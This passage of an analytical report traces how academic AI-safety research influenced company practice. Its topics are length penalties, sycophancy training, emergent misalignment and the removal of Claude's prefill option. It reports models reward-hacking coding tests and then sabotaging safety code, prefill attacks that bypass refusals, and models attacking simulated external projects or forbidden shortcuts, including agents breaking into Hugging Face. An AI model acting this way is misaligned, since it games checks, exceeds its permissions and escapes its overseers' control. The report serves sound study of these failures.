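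Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that began at Berkeley, introduced a similar correction in August 2024. Its "style control" adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists, and became the default in 2025. These are changes to outside rankings, so they do not count as adoption by companies. They may still influence companies, which advertise their rankings and gain less from padding answers when the rankings correct for it.

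OpenAI has since made a comparable change to HealthBench, its test of how well models answer medical questions. Graders check each answer against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% and GPT-5.2 63.3%, although GPT-5.4's answers were 24% longer. By September, the company was deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. That penalty would have widened the gap between the two models' March scores from 0.7 points to about 4.5.

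OpenAI says it penalizes length because long answers can raise scores without being more useful. For the method, it cites the paper on HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinicians, and not the research from Texas or Stanford. The company's own researchers had also seen answers grow longer during RLHF years earlier. The penalty improves testing, but nothing links it to a university finding. It also affects only the reported score, so it does not show that OpenAI removed a length bias from the rewards it trains on.

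### Sycophancy after the GPT-4o incident

OpenAI documented its response to sycophancy unusually well. Its first remedy for GPT-4o was to change the system prompt, but OpenAI explains that training affects a model's answers more. For GPT-5, it scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main version. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

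The fall in sycophancy on the fixed test may overstate the improvement. If the graders for training and testing used the same definition of sycophancy, the model could have learned to score well without becoming equally candid in other ways. The trials with real users are better evidence, but they also depend on how OpenAI identified sycophantic answers.

OpenAI cites the withdrawal of its GPT-4o update as background to this training, but doesn't cite any academic study. The Stanford preprint on how flattery affects users appeared two months after GPT-5. There is therefore no documented university influence on this change in training. OpenAI also said it was consulting clinicians and researchers in human–computer interaction about how to define and measure unhealthy emotional dependence on a chatbot, so outside experts may have influenced its later tests.

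The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cards have no separate section on sycophancy, although both report tests of emotional reliance. The GPT-5.4 tests use simulated users in long conversations with the model, because some problems emerge only after many exchanges. Anthropic says its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 included an investigation of sycophancy. The company had been measuring sycophancy since 2022, so this continued its own research.

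### Company studies of emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, released their preprint on emergent misalignment in February 2025. By June, OpenAI had published the persona study by Wang and colleagues, which credits the preprint and extends its experiments. This meets the standard for citation and testing, at least in research models.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model in coding environments like those the company uses for Claude. Once the model had learned to cheat on the tests, it also behaved badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, even though the model still cheated. Anthropic said it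 was already using this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

The technique is closely related to a control condition in the original experiment, where training GPT-4o on insecure code did not make it broadly misaligned if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. This case reaches the training grade, but the credit is shared, because researchers outside Anthropic discovered the general effect, while Anthropic showed that it could arise in the kind of training it uses and tested the remedy there.

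The finding is less visible in routine testing before release. The table of contents of the Claude Fable 5 system card lists no test for emergent misalignment by name. One possible reason is that a system card describes the finished model, while the original experiments studied what happens when someone fine-tunes a finished model further.

### The end of pre-written openings for Claude

Developers using Claude through Anthropic's paid interface could once write the first words of its answer and have the model continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping introductions, enforcing a format and keeping Claude in character. In 2024, Qi and colleagues warned that attackers could use the same option to bypass refusals, and noted that other researchers had already done so.

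Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, a request that ends with a pre-written opening returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Earlier models still accept pre-written openings. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, about 20 months after the warning, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The change closes the route that Qi and colleagues described, but Anthropic's guidance mentions no attack or academic paper. Anthropic says it made the change because models now follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need the option. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the old uses and says Claude is now better at judging when to refuse.

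Security might still have been an unstated reason. However, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* openly gives a protective reason for another recent restriction. It says the company limits how customers can edit the context around Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. This makes Anthropic's silence about attacks slightly stronger evidence that security was not the reason for this change, though companies may prefer not to publicise a weakness that older models still have. The available evidence does not establish a link between this product change and the research.

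### Shared authors, grants and hiring

Findings also reach companies through employees who help with the research, often before publication. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Xiao Ma, Subhrajit Roy and Ahmad Beirami, co-wrote the work on shallow safety alignment. The extra term in Llama 3 shows that this route can be effective, since Meta researchers had helped to develop the method before the Llama team used it.

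Companies also support students directly. The OpenAI grant to Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda came from its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme announced in December 2023. The programme included $150,000 fellowships for graduate students, half for living costs and half for computing and other research expenses. Such grants let a company encourage work on problems it cares about and get to know possible recruits, but do not oblige it to use the results.

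Hiring moves knowledge that a paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed. Author lists reveal several moves:

- Olivia Watkins helped to create StrongREJECT at Berkeley and later co-wrote OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment.
- Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 research on training with users' ratings, later co-wrote a study at OpenAI by Guan and colleagues (2025). OpenAI uses its tests to measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning.
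- Samuel Bowman was the senior author of BBQ at New York University and later joined Anthropic, which still uses the benchmark.
- Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO at Stanford, joined OpenAI and helped to present its o3 model in April 2025.

These moves probably influenced company practice, but it is unclear how. Williams and Carroll's later study, for example, is about monitoring rather than user ratings. Anthropic might have used BBQ even without Bowman, as OpenAI did.

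Government researchers have a more direct route, because some companies let them test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute built a new evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that gave the model a difficult simulated hacking challenge and made it seem that internet access had been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI published the results in its system card, so this publicly funded finding immediately became part of the company's reported testing. In the card, OpenAI does not report any change to the model in response.

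### Failures companies found first and remedies they did not visibly adopt

In several cases, knowledge moved from companies to academics. Academics built on OpenAI's measurements of over-optimisation and Anthropic's measurements of sycophancy. Companies also discover failures in their own products that outsiders had little chance to see. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built one of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests. The test uses difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and adds a tempting but forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

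A company may also change its training in a way that looks like a response to academic work but has another source. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training models either to help fully or to refuse outright. It introduced "safe-completions", a method that rewards answers for being as helpful as safety rules allow. OpenAI's stated reason is that strict refusals work badly when a user's intent is unclear or when information has both harmless and dangerous uses, not the problem of memorised refusals described in research on shallow safety alignment. It refers to its own paper on the method.

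Companies have not visibly adopted some remedies from university research. No major developer is known to filter preference pairs by CHES score, as Razin and colleagues proposed, and developers could already add an SFT term, which is less wasteful. There is also no documented case of a leading company using the recovery examples or protective loss from Qi and colleagues, though a company that fine-tunes models for customers could apply the loss without disclosing it.

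### Why the reasons are usually missing

Companies report results far more readily than they explain changes in training. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to "new robustness safety training techniques", and describes improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It explains too little about most of these techniques for an outsider to tell whether any came from a university. The company might have trained the model to recover when a response starts harmfully, or used a different method.

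Even when companies publish the information, it can be hard to find. Chalkidis compares finding it to looking for a needle in a haystack, because relevant details may be in the appendices of 100-page documents or in other files they refer to. Companies also have understandable reasons for withholding details, including competition and the risk of helping attackers. As a result, the highest grade an outsider can establish is often lower than the true one.

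| Case | Highest grade established | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT at OpenAI | Testing, until early 2026 | Whether a poor score would have delayed a release |
| BBQ at Anthropic | Testing | Whether the results affect training |
| The added term in Llama 3 | Training | How much it improved the finished models |
| Emergent misalignment at Anthropic | Training | How much the outside work influenced the remedy |
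| OpenAI's checks on fine-tuned models | None | Why the company added them |
| Length penalty at OpenAI | None | Whether academic research prompted it |
| Sycophancy training for GPT-5 | None | Whether outside research influenced the score |
| The end of pre-written openings | None | Whether security was an unstated reason |

Half of these cases have no established grade, although in all four the company made a change that fits published research. Counting them as uptake would exaggerate academic influence, and treating them as proof that companies ignored the research would understate it.

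Companies could answer many such questions without revealing how their methods work. OpenAI explained in a few words why it filtered StrongREJECT, and Meta gave its reason for the added term in one sentence with two references.
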